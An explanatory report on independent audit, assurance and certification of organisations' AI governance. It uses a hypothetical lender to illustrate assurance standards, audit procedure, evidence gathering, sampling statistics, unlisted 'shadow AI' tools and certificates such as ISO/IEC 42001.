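# Independent audit, assurance and stress testing of companies' AI governance

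## What is independent assurance of AI governance?

In independent assurance of AI governance, examiners check whether an organisation directs its use of AI as it has committed to, and they state their conclusion in writing so that others can rely on it. AI governance here means the policies, roles, decisions and controls by which an organisation directs how it builds, buys and uses AI. A control is a required step meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem, such as a sign-off before a system goes live. Assurance takes most of its methods and terms from financial auditing. It applies as much to hospitals and employers that buy AI as to the companies that develop the most capable models.

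Suppose a bank uses an AI model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default and recommend approval or refusal. When the bank adopted the model, the board set three rules: the risk department must sign off each version before it goes live, a loan officer must review every refusal, and the board must hear of serious errors within the quarter. The directors now want to know whether staff follow these rules. If they asked the head of lending, who runs the system, that person would be judging their own department's work. The data scientists could tell them how accurate the model is, but even a very accurate model may have gone live without the risk department's sign-off.

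The rules are only part of the bank's AI governance, which begins with an inventory of every AI system in use and its named owner. The other controls will miss any system that nobody has listed. Someone writes a risk assessment for each system, and a named person or committee uses it to approve or refuse the system's use. Data rules set which customer records the developers may use and who may see them. If the bank buys the model, supplier checks establish what the vendor must disclose and when it must give notice of changes. After launch, staff monitor errors and complaints, an incident procedure sets out who may switch the system off, and the board receives regular reports on the results. Legara, in *What boards should demand from AI*, a newspaper article for company directors, treats the risk assessment as the foundation for everything else, because without a credible one neither audit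 nor assurance has a meaningful baseline.

An examiner can assess any of these controls for design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether the control would work if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether people carried it out consistently over a period. The bank's sign-off rule, for example, could be well designed but have been ignored since the spring.

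### Three parties and a yardstick

For accountants, the general standard for such work is the *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 Revised*, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on matters other than past financial information and applies to reports dated on or after 15 December 2015. The board has since written a separate standard for sustainability reporting, but according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISAE 3000 stays in use for other subjects. AI governance is one of them. The standard contains no method specific to examining AI. Legara calls it the natural home for AI assurance but concedes that AI-specific methods are still maturing.

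The IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022) defines an assurance engagement as one in which a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party under examination. An engagement therefore has at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination; in the bank, that is the executives in charge of lending. (Auditors also call the organisation they examine the auditee.) The practitioner carries out the examination. The intended users read the report and act on it; in the bank, they are the directors and perhaps a regulator.

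Directors and executives can count as separate parties even though they belong to the same bank. The framework that accompanies the standard, in the IAASB's *2021 Handbook Volume 3*, covers this situation, in which a supervisory board seeks assurance about information from the executive board of the same company. However, the responsible party cannot be the only user of an assurance engagement. If only the head of lending will read the report, the practitioner may still work by the same principles, but must state in the report that its use is restricted to that party.

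Either the bank or the practitioner can measure the bank's conduct. In an attestation engagement, the bank measures its own conduct and the practitioner tests the result. For example, the bank's executives might state that the controls over the loan model worked throughout the year, and the practitioner would test that statement. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the conduct and reports the outcome. The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and lets practitioners adapt it for direct ones.

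Either way, the practitioner needs criteria, meaning the standard, law or policy to judge the bank against. "The risk department signed off each version before it went live" would work, but "the bank uses AI responsibly" is too vague, because two competent examiners could look at the same files and disagree. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant to the users' decisions, complete, reliable enough for different practitioners to reach similar results, neutral and understandable. Users must also have access to them. Criteria can come from a law or an international standard, but an internal code of conduct can also serve, as can even the number of times a committee should meet in a year.

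This latitude is convenient for companies that write their own AI policies, but it is also where an assurance report can most easily become weak. The requirement that matters most here is completeness. If the bank's policy never mentions fairness between groups of applicants, a finding that staff followed the policy leaves out something that directors and regulators would want to know. The practitioner has to judge whether the criteria are suitable before using them, and cannot use unsuitable criteria even at a lower level of assurance.

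### How sure is the examiner?

ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, which differ in engagement risk. The IAASB uses this term for the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to the reader). For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk, but the result must still increase users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential".

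The wording of a report's conclusion shows its level of assurance. A reasonable assurance report on the bank might state that, in the practitioner's opinion, the controls over the loan model operated effectively, in all material respects, from January to December. A limited assurance report would state that nothing had come to the practitioner's attention to suggest otherwise. The second conclusion depends heavily on how hard the practitioner looked, a difference that a hurried reader could miss.

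The standard also requires different work for each level. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers how the company prepared its information, identifies areas where a material misstatement is likely, and focuses testing on them. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must assess the risks of misstatement and understand the internal controls over that information. This includes evaluating the design of the relevant controls and doing more than asking the staff in charge to confirm that the controls are in place. At the bank, the practitioner might inspect the sign-off records as well as interview the person who keeps them.

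Neither reasonable nor limited assurance is defined by a percentage. The IAASB describes limited assurance as a range from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so limited assurance reports on two banks may rest on very different amounts of work. A practitioner who cannot find the evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason, and must instead qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw.

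### What assurance is not

Companies buy several other kinds of checks on AI, and their names overlap in ordinary use. The checks differ in what the examiner looks at, who the examiner is, what standard the examiner applies, and who reads the findings.

| Activity | Object | Examiner | Yardstick | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External audit for assurance | Policies, controls and records | Independent practitioner | Law, standard or suitable company policy | Board, regulator, customers, investors |
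| Certification | A management system, product or service | Certification body | A published standard | Customers and business partners |
| Model evaluation | Behaviour and abilities of a particular model | Developer or outside testers | Test questions and thresholds | Developers and those who decide on release |
| Red teaming | Weak points of a system or its safeguards | Testers in the role of attacker | An attack goal, often with no pass mark | Security and development teams |
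| Consultancy | Whatever the client wants help with | Adviser | The client's aims | The client |
| Internal audit | Governance, risk management and controls | Staff or contractors who answer to the board | Policy, law or standard | Board and management |

An audit systematically gathers and tests evidence against criteria, and assurance is the conclusion that the practitioner draws from that evidence for others to rely on. Certification ends in a formal statement that something meets a standard. A certification body may be accredited, meaning that a higher body has recognised it as competent and impartial. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains that in Britain the national accreditation service, UKAS, grants this recognition. The roadmap uses "AI assurance" more loosely than accountants do, to mean any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating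 whether an AI system is trustworthy, including work that developers do on their own products. A company's brochure could use the phrase in either sense, so it is worth checking which one the company means.

Consultancy is the activity that companies most easily pass off as assurance, because the same firms sell both and both end in a report. In consultancy, the client and the adviser agree the scope, and the work is generally for the client's benefit alone. The IAASB tells practitioners to distinguish consultancy reports clearly from assurance reports and not to use the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" inappropriately in them. In another variant, the agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client chooses the steps and the practitioner reports only the facts, for instance that 3 of 40 sign-off forms had no signature. Readers decide for themselves what the facts mean.

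The results of one activity can serve as evidence in another. An auditor of the bank who knows little about machine learning may bring in a specialist to test the model, and may accept the specialist's findings as evidence after checking that the work is adequate. The auditor alone is responsible for the conclusion.

### The firm that wrote the policy

Suppose the bank had no AI policy and paid a firm to help write one. A year later, it asks the same firm to report to the board on how the policy is working. Under the table's headings, the firm could pass for an external auditor, because it comes from outside the bank, gathers evidence, has a written policy to test against, and produces a report for the directors.

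The firm helped write the policy, which is a problem because the policy has two functions. It is the standard for judging whether staff follow the rules, but it is also what the firm must examine when the board asks whether the rules are any good. Writing the standard does not by itself disqualify a practitioner, since the IAASB's framework allows for direct engagements in which the practitioner develops the criteria. But the policy is also part of the bank's own system of control, so to report a flaw in its design, the firm would have to report a flaw in work the bank has already paid it for.

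If a firm wrote the rules it audits, checking only whether staff comply would only partly resolve its conflict of interest. The firm would still have to judge whether the criteria are suitable, and so would have to approve its own text as complete and neutral. It would also have a motive to blame staff for failures. When loan officers skip a step, they may have been careless, or the rule may have been impossible to follow in the time available, and the firm that wrote the rule would prefer to find carelessness.

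Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if they have no reason to believe it will breach the ethical requirements, including independence. The IAASB's framework counts both independence of mind and independence in appearance. The professional codes contain the detailed tests for how much earlier work is too much. In this case, the sound course is for the firm to give management its views as a consultant and for the board to hire someone else for assurance. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, applies the same reasoning within companies. It says internal auditors should decline to give assurance on activities they are responsible for, or recently were.

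### Three lines, the board and the outsider

Several groups inside the bank will have checked the loan model before any outsider arrives. The "three lines" model is the usual way to describe these groups. British financial firms were already using a version of it by 2003, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), an article by Protecht, which sells risk-management software. The IIA popularised the model worldwide in 2013 and restated it in July 2026, mainly for boards, without changing its core structure.

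The first line is the people who do the work and own its risks. In the bank, these are the lending department and the team that operates the model, who carry out most of the controls. The second line is the specialists in risk, compliance and information security, who advise the lending department, monitor it and challenge its decisions. They may report straight to the board, but the IIA holds that they are never fully independent of management, because their advice forms part of management's decisions. The third line is internal audit, which takes no management decisions and answers to the board. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the head in private.

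The board and the outside examiner both sit outside the lines. The board delegates the running of the bank to management, decides how much risk the bank should take, and accounts to shareholders, regulators and others for the result. The IIA says external providers give additional assurance, either because laws and regulators expect it or because management or the board wants to supplement the internal sources. Internal auditors are independent of management but are still part of the bank, so their assurance may satisfy its directors but not a regulator or a refused applicant. Legara therefore advises boards to consider a third-party audit for AI systems with serious effects on customers, employees or the public.

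In practice, the lines overlap. The IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards when the head of internal audit takes on second-line duties, but Protecht doubts that safeguards resolve every concern about people reviewing their own work. Practitioners are less concerned. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, cites a survey in which 80% of audit and risk professionals saw no threat to internal audit's independence from responsibilities shared by the second and third lines. The respondents were judging arrangements in their own profession, so the survey is better evidence of their comfort with sharing responsibilities than of how many faults they miss.

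Sharing work also makes it harder for the bank's directors to tell how much was independently checked. The IIA's standards require the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work, which saves effort and can expose gaps. But if the compliance team counts the sign-offs, internal audit relies on that count, and the outside examiner relies on internal audit, the board receives three reassuring reports based on one count. A director can discover this by asking each provider who examined the records.

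### Checking the model and checking the organisation

Suppose that in March an outside laboratory tests version 3 of the bank's model on several thousand past applications. The model passes because it predicts default well and its error rates are about the same for men and women and across age groups.

In May the vendor delivers version 4 and, as the contract requires, gives notice by email to the owner named in the bank's inventory, who left in the winter. Version 4 goes live without the risk department's signature, and nobody at the bank is in a position to know whether it is better than version 3. Loan officers review every refusal, but their target is ninety files an hour, or forty seconds each, and they confirm nearly all of them. Complaints about wrong refusals pile up in customer service, which has no way to pass them to the board. The laboratory's report is still correct in every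 detail. An auditor who compared the model's change log with the sign-off register, checked the time stamps on the reviews and traced a few complaints would find that the bank had broken one of the board's rules, reduced another to a formality and had no means of keeping the third.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what an audit can examine along these lines. The paper is about frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art, but the division also fits the bank. Model-level audits examine a model's behaviour and abilities. System-level audits examine the technical and organisational systems around it, such as access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who may approve a release, who can override that decision,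 and how bad news reaches the board. The laboratory worked at the model level, while the missing signature and the stranded complaints are governance-level problems.

The argument for looking beyond the model is that many failures never show up in its answers. For example, a thief could still copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, of a model proven to refuse dangerous requests. Gomez and colleagues also argue that model-level findings go out of date fastest, because models and methods of attack keep changing, while findings about governance last longest and cost least to obtain. They base these ratings on argument rather than measurement, and the low cost deserves some suspicion, because reading a committee's terms of reference is quick but finding out whether the committee ever refused anything takes longer. At the end of 2025, they found that outside checks on frontier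 developers were mostly limited to security certificates and tests of particular abilities and safeguards, with little evidence of assurance over company-wide governance.

A governance audit cannot replace laboratory testing either. The bank might follow every one of its rules and still turn away the wrong people because the fairness test in its policy measures the wrong thing. An auditor who asked whether the policy was complete might notice this, but one who took the policy as given would accurately report that the bank had followed it.

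## How does an outside audit work, and what does it examine?

In an outside audit of AI governance, the auditor agrees a scope with the organisation, gathers and tests evidence, reports the findings, and later checks whether managers have fixed the problems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes these steps in a guide for the organisations it audits, and has also released the workbook its auditors fill in. The ICO looks only at how organisations handle personal data, so a company-wide audit would cover more, but the steps would follow much the same order.

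A hypothetical lender lists 40 AI systems in its inventory, for tasks such as scoring loan applications, flagging suspected fraud and sorting customers' emails. Last year it made 240 changes to these systems. Its policy requires a signed risk and data review before each change goes live, and the board has hired an outside firm to check whether staff follow the policy.

### Agreeing the scope

The auditor and the lender first agree on which systems, offices and months the audit will cover, and which criteria the auditor will apply. Here the main criterion is the lender's own rule about signed reviews. The ICO uses a draft letter of engagement as the agenda for its first meeting and issues the formal letter within a few days. It chooses what to audit from 13 areas, including governance, contracts with third parties, statistical accuracy, bias and human review. Before the meeting, its auditors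 ask colleagues about complaints against the organisation, so they do not rely entirely on the organisation's own account of its risks.

At this stage, a company can make a good result more likely without hiding anything. The lender could exclude its debt-collection arm from the audit, or offer its policies but not its logs. The engagement letter should therefore name the records, systems and staff that the auditor may reach, and the final report should list whatever the parties left out. Managers may also have a say in whom the auditors interview. In an ICO audit, the organisation draws up the interview schedule in consultation with the audit team, which saves time. To learn how loan officers treat refusals, an auditor could instead pick a few officers from the staff list.

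### From a list to a ranking

Next the auditor asks for the AI inventory, which should list each system's owner, purpose, supplier and input data, and the people its results affect. Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, advises organisations in its guide *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) to give AI they buy the same attention as AI they build. *Internal audit's role in guiding AI responsibly*, an article in the trade publication Accounting Today, puts mapping the use of AI before judging its governance.

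The auditor cannot examine 40 systems in equal depth, so it next ranks them by risk. When the ICO decides which organisations to audit, it considers how many people a failure could affect, how sensitive their data is, and how much damage or distress could follow. It also looks at past complaints and breaches. The auditor can use the same factors to rank systems within one company. At the lender, the loan-scoring model would come near the top and the email sorter near the bottom, unless the sorter also determines which complaints a person reads.

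The auditor's first ranking of the systems should be provisional because it relies on descriptions that the systems' owners wrote. An owner may describe a system as minor because its intended use was minor. If the auditor later learns that staff rely on it for something more important, the auditor should move it up the ranking.

### Walking through a control

The auditor first checks whether each control in scope could work. This is usually done through a walk-through, in which the auditor follows one case from start to finish with the people who handle it. At the lender, the case might be a June update to the loan-scoring model. A developer requested the change, a risk officer and a privacy officer signed the review, and an engineer released the new version.

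During the walk-through, the auditor looks for gaps in the design. The engineer may be able to release a version without the signatures, or the review form may not ask whether the new version uses different customer data. The privacy officer may be allowed to comment but not to refuse. A supplier might update its model overnight, leaving the lender's staff nothing to sign until the change is live. The auditor can report a flaw as serious as this last one without testing dozens of forms, because a review after release cannot stop a faulty version from going live.

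Even if the design is sound, the auditor still knows very little about the other 239 changes. To judge operating effectiveness, the auditor needs evidence from across the year, and some kinds are much stronger than others. The ICO's workbook has separate columns for documentation, interviews and testing beside each control, so readers can see which of these a rating rests on. Interviews are quick and explain why people do what they do, but staff may describe the rule instead of what they actually do. Documents made at the time are stronger evidence. Watching people work is useful, although they may take more care when observed. Re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check and compares the results, is usually the most convincing.

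Auditors also ask senior managers to confirm in writing that they have met their responsibilities and supplied complete information. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2024) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which federal auditors use, allows such letters to supplement other evidence but not to replace it. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor must treat the refusal as a limit on the audit's scope. The manual concerns financial statements, but much of its method for testing controls also applies to AI.

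### What counts as evidence

The table lists typical evidence for the eight areas that an AI governance audit most often needs to cover. Many entries follow the ICO's workbook, adapted to the lender. An impact assessment here is a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data a system uses.

| Area | Documents and logs | People to interview | Test to perform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Job descriptions, committee minutes, recorded approvals and refusals | Directors, system owners | Trace a decision to someone with authority to make it |
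| Data origin and personal data | Data-flow map, impact assessment, licences, deletion log | Privacy officer, data engineers | Trace training records to their source; search for data past its deletion date |
| Suppliers' models | Contract, checks before purchase, supplier's test results, change notices | Purchasing staff, supplier's staff | Run the model on the lender's own past cases |
| Fairness and performance | Test plan, error limits, results by group | Data scientists, risk officers | Recalculate error rates from the raw outputs |
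| Human oversight | Caseloads, time stamps, overturned decisions, training records | Loan officers as well as their managers | Insert cases in which the reviewer ought to overrule the AI |
| Change management | Release log, version history, signed reviews | Developers, reviewers | Match releases to reviews by version and date |
| Monitoring | Alert limits, alert history, records of action taken | Operations staff | Feed in test data that should set off an alert |
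| Incidents | Incident and complaint logs, escalation rules, board reports | Customer service staff, incident manager | Follow a complaint from receipt to resolution |

To assess accountability, the auditor should check the minutes of the committee that approves the lender's AI systems to see whether it has ever refused one. If it has approved all 40 without conditions, the committee may not be reviewing them closely, or the lender may have proposed only good systems. The auditor would need to read the papers behind a few approvals to find out which.

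A company's documents can be complete and still misdescribe how data is used. *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports the ICO's audits of developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Some providers had built databases by collecting details from millions of people's profiles on job sites and social media, and recruiters and candidates rarely knew. Several wrongly called themselves "processors", a legal term for firms that handle data only on a client's instructions, when they were deciding how to use the data. An auditor who checked only that each contract assigned the roles would have missed this. The lender's auditor should compare the contract with what the supplier does with applicants' data, including whether it trains other clients' models on it.

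Repeating a company's fairness test does not reveal errors in the gender or ethnicity labels it uses. The ICO found that some recruitment tools guessed these labels, sometimes from a candidate's name alone, and it judged such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring bias. If the lender's data scientists had used similar guesses, an auditor who repeated their calculation would get the same reassuring figures, so the auditor has to ask where the labels came from. If a supplier built the model, the lender may have only a summary of the supplier's tests. The auditor can then run the model on the lender's past cases, or report that the lender bought it without adequate evidence.

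Interviews are most likely to mislead auditors about human oversight. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* presents findings on automated decisions in hiring. It was published on 31 March 2026 and draws on more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) summarises the main finding: most employers thought their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence showed that the tools were making them, with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO dealt with these employers through voluntary engagement rather than an audit, and employers who volunteer may differ from the rest. Even so, the gap between belief and practice is a good reason not to accept a manager's description of human review.

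The workbook suggests stronger tests. It calls for evidence that reviewers can overrule the AI, and for a documented estimate of how long a meaningful review takes, which the auditor can compare with reviewers' caseloads. It also recommends "mystery shopping", in which the organisation gives the system misleading data to see whether the human reviewer disagrees with the result. At the lender, this could mean adding a few fictional applicants who have sound finances but whom the system has marked for refusal. A loan officer who confirms these refusals is probably not reading the files.

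The lender's incident log might be empty because nothing went wrong or because staff never report anything, and the auditor can tell which by comparing the log with customer complaints. The auditor should be equally suspicious of a monitoring dashboard that has never raised an alert. The workbook would have the lender set a limit on discriminatory results and stop using the system if it exceeds that limit. Auditors can also run a simulated incident, a form of stress test. In change management, the workbook treats very frequent releases as a possible sign that nobody is checking them properly.

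### Fifty-nine changes and no exception

The auditor now checks whether reviewers signed off changes throughout the year. The list of 240 changes must come from the software that records each release. If the auditor drew the sample from the folder of signed forms instead, every change in it would have a form, and the lender would pass even if reviewers had never signed off other changes.

The auditor must also define what counts as an exception before looking at any forms. It could be a missing signature, a signature dated after the release, or a reviewer who approved their own change. Under the GAO's manual, if the organisation cannot find a document and no other evidence can take its place, the auditor counts the item as an exception.

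From the 240 changes the auditor picks 59 at random and finds a valid review for every one. To see what this is worth, imagine that 5% of all changes had gone live without a review. Any one randomly chosen change would then have a 95% chance of passing. The chance that 59 in a row would pass is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048

If the failure rate were 5%, a sample with no failures would turn up less than one time in twenty, and a higher rate would make it rarer still. The auditor can therefore reject a failure rate of 5% or more at 95% confidence. This means that the method would wrongly clear a lender with a 5% failure rate about once in twenty audits, not that there is a 95% chance that the lender follows its policy.

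The calculation is a little conservative here because it assumes an unlimited number of changes, whereas each change the auditor checks leaves fewer unchecked. Five per cent of 240 is 12 changes, and the chance that a random 59 would miss all 12 is about 3%. A standard from ASTM (2009), an American standards body, handles this situation with the hypergeometric distribution, which takes the size of the population into account. By that method, the lender's auditor would have needed only 52 clean items. With 59, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 10 of the 240 changes lacked a review, but one of those could be the update to the loan-scoring model.

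One exception makes the claim harder to support. The auditor must now allow for two ways in which a bad lender could pass, with no exceptions or with exactly one:

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

The smallest sample for which this holds is 93. If the auditor stopped at 59 with one exception, they could rule out only failure rates above about 8%.

| Exceptions found | Sample in the GAO's table (90% confidence) | Sample at 95% confidence, large population | Sample at 95% confidence, 240 changes |
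|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 59 | 52 |
| 1 | 78 | 93 | 80 |

The GAO's samples are smaller because it usually uses a 90% confidence level, on the grounds that auditors also learn about controls from walk-throughs, observation and other tests. Its table assumes a population of more than 5,000 items, though it notes that population size makes little difference unless the sample exceeds about 10% of the whole. The lender's sample is above that threshold, at nearly 25%. A reader who learns only that an auditor "tested a sample" should ask for its size, the number of exceptions, the confidence level and the failure rate the auditor would tolerate.

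An auditor who starts with a sample of 59 and, on finding one exception, adds another 34 to reach 93 makes it easier for a bad lender to pass. For a lender with a true failure rate of 5%, the chance of passing rises from about 5% to about 7.5%. The GAO says auditors should generally not expand a sample this way unless they planned to from the start, and should consult a sampling specialist first. An auditor who expects an occasional exception should choose the larger sample at the outset.

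An overall result can also hide weak controls in one part of the company. Suppose 40 of the 240 changes were to suppliers' models, which a different team reviews. A random sample of 59 would contain about 10 of them. If that team had missed 5% of its reviews, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the 10 showed a missed review, so the auditor would learn little about the team's work. The GAO's advice on organisations with several locations applies here. Where controls are not part of one common system, the auditor should draw separate samples and evaluate each by itself.

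A valid signature doesn't prove that the review was done well. To check that, the auditor could take a handful of the 59, repeat the risk and data review from the original papers, and see whether the reviewer missed anything important. The sample would be too small to support statistical conclusions, but the board would still want to know if two reviews out of five had overlooked that a new version used customers' postcodes.

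### Nine tools that nobody listed

While examining payment records, the auditor notices a monthly charge from an AI company that does not appear in the inventory. The auditor searches further and finds nine unlisted tools. The collections team uses one to draft letters to borrowers in arrears, a recruiter uses another to rank job applicants, and an analyst has been pasting customer files into a third to summarise them. In two cases, a supplier had added an AI feature to software that the lender already used. This unapproved use of AI, sometimes called "shadow AI", can happen without bad intent.

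The 59 clean results give no information about these nine tools, because the tools' changes were not on the list of 240 from which the auditor drew the sample. Even testing all 240 changes would not have helped. If the nine tools changed as often as the listed systems, at six changes a year each, there were 54 further changes, and nobody reviewed any of them. The lender would then have skipped the review for at least 54 of 294 changes, or about 18%, although the auditor's calculation for the listed systems would still be correct.

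For this reason the GAO tells auditors to test whether a population is complete before they sample from it. The most useful records are the ones people keep for other purposes. Invoices and expense claims reveal subscriptions, sign-on records show which outside services staff use, and network logs show where the company's data goes. A search of the lender's own software may find code that calls an AI company's model. In its workbook, the ICO asks organisations to map data flows across the whole supply chain, so auditors can also look into any customer data that goes to an unlisted destination. It also helps to ask junior staff what they use, preferably with a promise that they won't be punished for answering.

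All of these searches can miss some AI use. An employee who types a customer's details into a free chatbot on a personal phone, for example, may leave no trace in the company's records. An auditor can therefore prove that an inventory is incomplete, but can only gather evidence that it is complete. A careful report would describe the searches and what they found.

The nine tools missing from the inventory also change what the auditor can conclude. The auditor has good evidence, within the limits of the sample, that the lender reviewed changes to the 40 systems in its inventory, but the broader claim that the lender reviews changes to its AI systems is false. A hurried director could confuse the two claims, so the report should put the missing tools next to the sampling result, not in an appendix.

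### From finding to follow-up

The GAO breaks a finding into five elements: what the auditor found, the criterion, the cause, the possible effect and a recommendation. At the lender, the auditor found staff using nine AI tools that were not in the inventory, although the policy requires a review before any change to an AI system goes live. The cause might be that staff can buy cheap subscriptions without involving the purchasing department. As a result, nobody checked whether customer data left the company or whether the recruiter's tool was fair. If the auditor recommended only "update the inventory", the lender could list the nine tools without fixing the cause. A better recommendation would cover small purchases and new features in existing software.

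The auditor then rates how serious each finding is. In the ICO's report template, each recommendation has a priority based on the risk it addresses, and the workbook grades these priorities from low to urgent. The ICO also rates the assurance for every area as high, reasonable, limited or very limited. "Limited" here means the organisation has considerable room for improvement, which is not what it means in an accountant's report.

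ICO auditors raise concerns with managers at the end of each day, before the final report, so that staff can look for further evidence while the auditors are still there. This prevents mistakes, such as reporting a review as missing when it is in another folder. It also gives staff time to write a review that never existed, so an auditor should check a document's creation date as well as the date printed on it.

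The ICO usually sends its draft within 10 to 15 working days of the audit. The organisation must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, and state how, when and by whom it will carry out those it accepts. In the recruitment audits, organisations accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations, partly accepted 3% and rejected none. The high rate is not surprising, because they had agreed to the audit and were answering their regulator, and accepting a recommendation is easier than carrying it out. The ICO later reviewed progress and supporting evidence at certain organisations where significant risks remained.

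At the lender, a proper follow-up would repeat the test that exposed the problem rather than accept a manager's email saying it was fixed. Six months later, the auditor could search the payment and sign-on records again for any new tools missing from the inventory.

Outsiders may see little of what an audit finds. The ICO publishes an executive summary but keeps the detailed findings private. It also warns that an inspection of three to five days cannot be conclusive when an organisation handles a large volume of personal data, and it described its recruitment findings as a "snapshot in time". Under the GAO's manual, auditors likewise have no duty to monitor an organisation's controls after the date of their report.

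### A framework and its first trials

An auditor could carry out all these steps and still miss the most important problem, so it matters whether anyone has tried such a procedure and studied the results. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed one at Carnegie Mellon University and tested it on two real systems, as they describe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They say such a procedure should cover both how people built a system and the results it produces, include every stage of the system's life and everyone involved in it, give the examiner clear instructions, give the organisation concrete recommendations, and be backed by evidence that it is usable and effective. They cite a review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of this kind.

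The framework consists of four documents. A responsibility matrix shows what leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities should do at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after launch. An interview protocol gives the examiner questions for each group. The examiner also collects data, code, models and documentation, then uses a "maturity matrix" to grade each topic's process and outcome separately on four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". A report template gives rules for combining these grades into one overall result.

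The lowest of the four overall results means that the examiner did not have enough access to judge. The next is for systems that fall short of basic industry expectations, the third for those that meet them without evidence of best practice, and the highest for those that also meet best practice. This order is sensible because a company gains nothing by withholding its records. The researchers use some terms differently from auditors. They use "audit" mainly for checks on results after launch, and "third-party" for anyone outside the team that builds and runs the system, which could include a company's own internal auditors.

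The first trial concerned a tool for tagging business documents that a large private firm had already shut down. The researchers interviewed four of the firm's employees. The second concerned a tool, still in testing, to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. For that trial, the researchers interviewed seven people, three of them end users.

The interviews revealed problems that an accuracy test would not. At the private firm, leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Its designer said that the team ended up "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end user had wanted concrete information about the tool's effects but had no way to get it. Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both projects, and the housing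 tool had gone through three versions of its development team. The researchers conclude that examiners should start early, before people leave and while mistakes are easy to fix.

They also interviewed six experts: three with experience at large financial companies, two lawyers at a car manufacturer and the director of a non-profit organisation. Most found the framework comprehensive and expected professionals to learn it easily. But three, including both lawyers, warned that examiners with different skills or judgement could make errors, which might be severe for a risky system. One found the framework too general, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. One of the lawyers could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

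These opinions are useful for improving the design, but they are weak evidence that it works. The researchers found the experts through contacts and referrals, and the experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation, without using it. The trials were more demanding but tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not validate the half of the framework that concerns outcomes. They also used interviews from the first trial to design the maturity matrix, then applied it to the same system. No members of the affected communities took part. PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the centre that funded the work, alongside a US government standards agency.

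Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. They say a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study over several years to see whether organisations that used the framework improved more than others. Their trials also don't show how much an examiner misses. A smaller experiment could measure this by planting a few unlisted AI tools and unsigned reviews in a company, then having two teams audit it separately.

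## What do AI governance certificates and assurance reports attest?

AI governance certificates and assurance reports attest that an organisation or product met specific criteria, at the time and within the limits stated in the document. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. A SOC 2 report, a format designed by American accountants, covers the controls over a service that a company provides to others. The newer AIUC-1 certificates cover individual AI agents, which are AI systems that answer questions and also take actions, such as changing a customer's records.

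The lender in the earlier example hired its own auditor, but a supplier with hundreds of customers will rarely let each of them send one. Suppose the lender wants to buy an AI agent that answers borrowers' questions and can reschedule their repayments. The supplier sends a 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate instead of opening its records. The lender has to work out what each of these proves about the agent.

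### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management of AI

ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), sets requirements for the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage AI. Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses AI can adopt it. ISO and IEC, the international bodies that publish the standard, leave certification to separate certification bodies.

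The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The company must decide what its management system covers and whose interests it must consider (clause 4), and its top managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). The company must also assess the risks of its AI, choose how to treat them, and assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society (clause 6). Clause 7 concerns resources, competent staff and records. Clause 8 requires the company to carry out its plans and to repeat the assessments at planned intervals or when something important changes. The company must then monitor the results, conduct internal audits and have top managers review the whole system (clause 9), and correct failures and deal with their causes (clause 10).

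Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls. Nine cover the life cycle of an AI system, including design, testing, release, monitoring and event logs. Five concern data, including its quality and origin, and five concern resources such as computing power and staff skills. Four cover impact assessment, and four cover what the company tells users and others, for instance about incidents. The other eleven cover policies, internal roles, responsible use, and dealings with suppliers and customers.

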